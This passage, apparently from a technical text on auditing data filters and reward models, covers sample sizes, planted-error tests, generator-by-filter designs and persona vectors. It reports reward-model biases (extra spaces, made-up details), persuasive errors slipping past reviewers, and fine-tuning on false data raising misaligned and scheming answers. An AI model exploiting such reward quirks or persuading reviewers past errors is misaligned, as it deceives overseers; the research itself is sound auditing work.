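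A scorer that responded to neither trait would be right about half the time, so PickScore must have favoured the typical picture. GPT-5's 51% to 56% is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the errors and the researchers counted ties as failures. The human result is also limited, because the judges were asked which picture matched the prompt, not which they liked. A Midjourney user choosing a favourite might well pick the cat. Measuring how much people like typical pictures would require pairs in which both pictures match the prompt.

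Mild preferences take many pairs to detect. If people prefer one version with probability $p$, the number of pairs needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For a 55% preference,

$$n=\left(\frac{0.98+0.42}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780.$$

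Detecting a 60% preference takes about 190 pairs, and detecting the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward reported for overused words would take about 3,400. With 100 pairs, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, researchers could expect to detect only preferences of about 64% or more. The formula assumes one independent choice per pair, so asking ten people about each of 78 pairs isn't equivalent to using 780 separate pairs.

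In many filters, reviewers judge one candidate at a time, and a side-by-side display may draw their attention to a difference they would otherwise miss. The auditor can instead show each version to different reviewers and compare acceptance rates. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 reviews of each version.

### Searching for traits nobody suspected

Matched pairs only test traits that someone thought to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for others. A language model reads sampled answers with their reward scores and proposes traits that the high-scoring ones share. Another model writes versions of answers with and without each trait. The program keeps the traits that raise the reward but make the answer worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then generates variations on those traits and tests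 them too.

The team searched 20 topics for faults in a reward model that led a public ranking. They found 17 candidate biases in seven topics, and ten held up on new prompts with three different rewriters. In the strangest, the reward model scored answers about politics higher when they had three spaces between words. The search arrived at this bias through spelling mistakes and repeated words, both of which lowered the score. On questions about invented events, the reward model also scored answers higher when they included made-up details, although the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

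To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model. The search was most likely to propose the right trait when many of the sampled answers had it and many didn't. It worked poorly for traits that were nearly always present or nearly always absent, a limit that also applies to records. The reward model may therefore still have biases in the 13 topics where the search found none.

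The search also can't find a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. If Claude liked a confident tone as much as the reward model did, confidence would never count as a fault. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human choices as the standard instead. It starts from 50 preference pairs and keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagreed with people and editing the answer in both directions changed the score as predicted. This works for auditing a reward model but not for auditing people, because a bias that people passed on to the reward model would cause no disagreement. Finding such a bias requires a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

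### Planting errors and reviewing a random share

Known errors provide such a standard. The auditor takes answers that experts have confirmed as correct, inserts one error into some of them, and mixes both kinds into the reviewers' usual queue. The acceptance rate for the altered answers measures how often the filter misses that error, regardless of how often the generator makes it. If the auditor planted the same error in confident and hedged versions of an answer, the measured acceptance rates would replace the invented ones in the four-cell example. The auditor must remove the altered answers before training.

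Roy and colleagues planted one error in each wrong picture, in number, colour or position. People failed to choose the correct picture in 9% to 18% of pairs. They would probably miss more errors in ordinary reviewing, where they have no correct picture to compare.

Planted errors can make a filter look better than it is. They are often simple, whereas the errors that survive training against reviewers are persuasive, as Wen and colleagues found. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully.

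Experts can judge a random sample of accepted and rejected candidates without knowing the filter's decisions. This covers the errors that a generator actually makes. Roy and colleagues did this for the two vision models that had filtered their pictures. A trained evaluator scored 900 pictures, half accepted and half rejected, and reached a different decision from the models' on 14.11%.

If experts review equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, their results need to be reweighted by the filter's acceptance rate. Suppose they find that 10% of the accepted answers are bad and 18% of the rejected ones are good, for an average error rate of 14%. If the filter accepts 20% of candidates, then out of every 1,000 it accepts 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, and rejects 144 good answers and 656 bad ones. It therefore accepts only 3% of the bad answers but rejects 44% of the good ones, which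 a review of the accepted answers alone would not show.

The experts' judgment is the weak point, since a persuasive answer can mislead them too. A second automated filter isn't a substitute for them. The two vision models' scores correlated at 0.88 with each other, but their average correlated at only 0.72 with the human evaluator's, so the models may have made some of the same mistakes.

### Crossing generators with filters

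An auditor with several generators and several filters can find out which one a trait follows. Every generator answers the same prompts, and every filter judges every generator's candidates. Here is an invented example with two of each, showing the share of answers that use bullet points:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 30% | 70% |
| Accepted by a filter that ignores bullets | 30% | 70% |
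| Accepted by a filter that accepts bulleted answers twice as often | 46% | 82% |

The gap between the columns comes from the generators and remains under both filters, while the change between the last two rows comes from the filter. The same preference doubles the odds of a bulleted answer for both generators, but it raises the share of bulleted answers by 16 percentage points for generator A and 12 for generator B. An auditor should compare odds, because comparing percentage points could make the preference look stronger for generator A.

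If a filter changes the odds by different factors for different generators, it is responding to something about a particular generator's answers. Fein and colleagues found this kind of bias in reward models, which favoured the styles of particular models. An auditor who tests only one generator could mistake such a bias for a general preference.

A learned filter may also have biases that don't come from the human choices it was trained on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten openly available reward models and found significant differences on several dimensions of human values, which they trace partly to the language models the reward models were built from. If a generator and a reward model are built from the same language model, it is hard to tell whether a bias they share entered the data through the generator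 or the filter. The comparison should therefore include reward models built from different language models but trained on the same human choices.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs, which compares filters while holding the answers fixed. Roy and colleagues had nine existing scorers judge pictures from three generators, but their main results combine the three generators. A full version gets expensive if the auditor also wants to examine the trained models, because three generators and three filters produce nine accepted sets, each needing at least one training run.

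### Training on a random sample

A trait shift in the accepted set doesn't establish what a model will learn from it. To measure that, a developer trains one copy of a model on the accepted set and another on an equally large random sample of the same candidates, with all other settings the same. If $T_0$ is a trait's average in the original model's outputs, and $T_{\text{acc}}$ and $T_{\text{rand}}$ are its averages after the two training runs, then

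$$T_{\text{acc}}-T_0=(T_{\text{acc}}-T_{\text{rand}})+(T_{\text{rand}}-T_0).$$

The first difference on the right is the filter's effect, and the second is the effect of training on this generator's answers at all, including any traits that an error-free filter would let through.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the most careful estimate, though its filter chose math prompts rather than answers and the training was reinforcement learning. Over 12 repetitions with a small Qwen model, the filter raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points over training without it. Choosing prompts at random lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, so the gain came from the filter's choices and not from the rest of the procedure. The filter beat random choice by 1.0 point (95% interval 0.4 to 1.7), although a more conservative calculation gave an interval that included zero. Random choice did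 better in two of the 12 repetitions, so a developer who ran the comparison once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The gain also depended on when it was measured, with the filter 3 points ahead of training without it a quarter of the way through.

The two training sets should also contain the same mix of prompts. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) trained a model on examples written by another model to sort cases into "up", "down" and "non-regulated". A random sample and the full data gave similar scores on the "up" class (0.10 and 0.12). Keeping the examples with the least uncertainty overall made the model much worse at recognising non-regulated cases, and accuracy was 16%. Applying the same filter separately within each class raised accuracy to 25%. The overall filter did harm by changing the mix of classes,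 which random sampling had not changed.

Other comparisons suggest that the benefit of filtering depends on the data and on how selective the filter is:

- In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), 4,000 examples chosen by a language model trained a better Llama model than random samples did. Its win rate, corrected for length, was 42.64%, close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, which was more than twice as large.
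- *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compared sets of equal size, such as 20,000 examples picked by a reward model and 20,000 picked at random. Filtering helped a lot on some datasets and much less on others.
- *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) found that a pass-or-fail test added little because it seldom rejected anything. Picking the best candidate for each case, rather than a random one, made the reasoning more useful for prediction by 0.43 to 0.56 on the paper's scale.

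Programs did the filtering in all five studies, which measured accuracy and similar kinds of performance, not tone or layout. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing for incidental traits by using random selection as the control for sycophancy, but they also filtered automatically, with a model.

### Predicting the change before training

Training two copies of a large model is expensive, so it would help to predict the change from the data. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed doing this with persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. A model produces responses with the trait and responses without it, and the vector is the difference between the model's average internal activations in the two groups:

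$$v=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

For any other text with activations $h$, the product $v\cdot h$ measures how much of the trait is present. Chen and colleagues found that a model's movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it later displayed the trait. They suggested measuring training data the same way to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning.

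An auditor could treat $v\cdot h$ as one more trait. Its average in the accepted set minus its average among all candidates would estimate the filter's contribution. Its average among all candidates minus its average in the model's ordinary answers would estimate the generator's.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how far such predictions can be trusted. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sport, graded by how wrong they were. Readings along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and scheming rose with the degree of error, both in the data before training and in the trained models. Among models trained on the math answers, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

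In a closer comparison, the vectors failed to predict which of two false datasets would do more damage. The researchers created two datasets for each of 12 false facts. One came from a model instructed to assert the fact without ever admitting that it was false, and the other described a world in which the fact was true. Training on the first produced more misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two scored about the same on all eight vectors. Both scored higher than matched true data on dishonesty, manipulativeness and hallucination, so the vectors did distinguish false data from true. Ordinary content filters flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets.

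The team's explanation is that the damage depends on whether the model comes to believe the false fact or merely learns to state it, which becomes clear only after training. Persona vectors also cover only the traits that someone chose beforehand. They could help a developer decide which accepted sets to examine first, but the developer would still need the random-sample comparison even if a set scored low on every vector.
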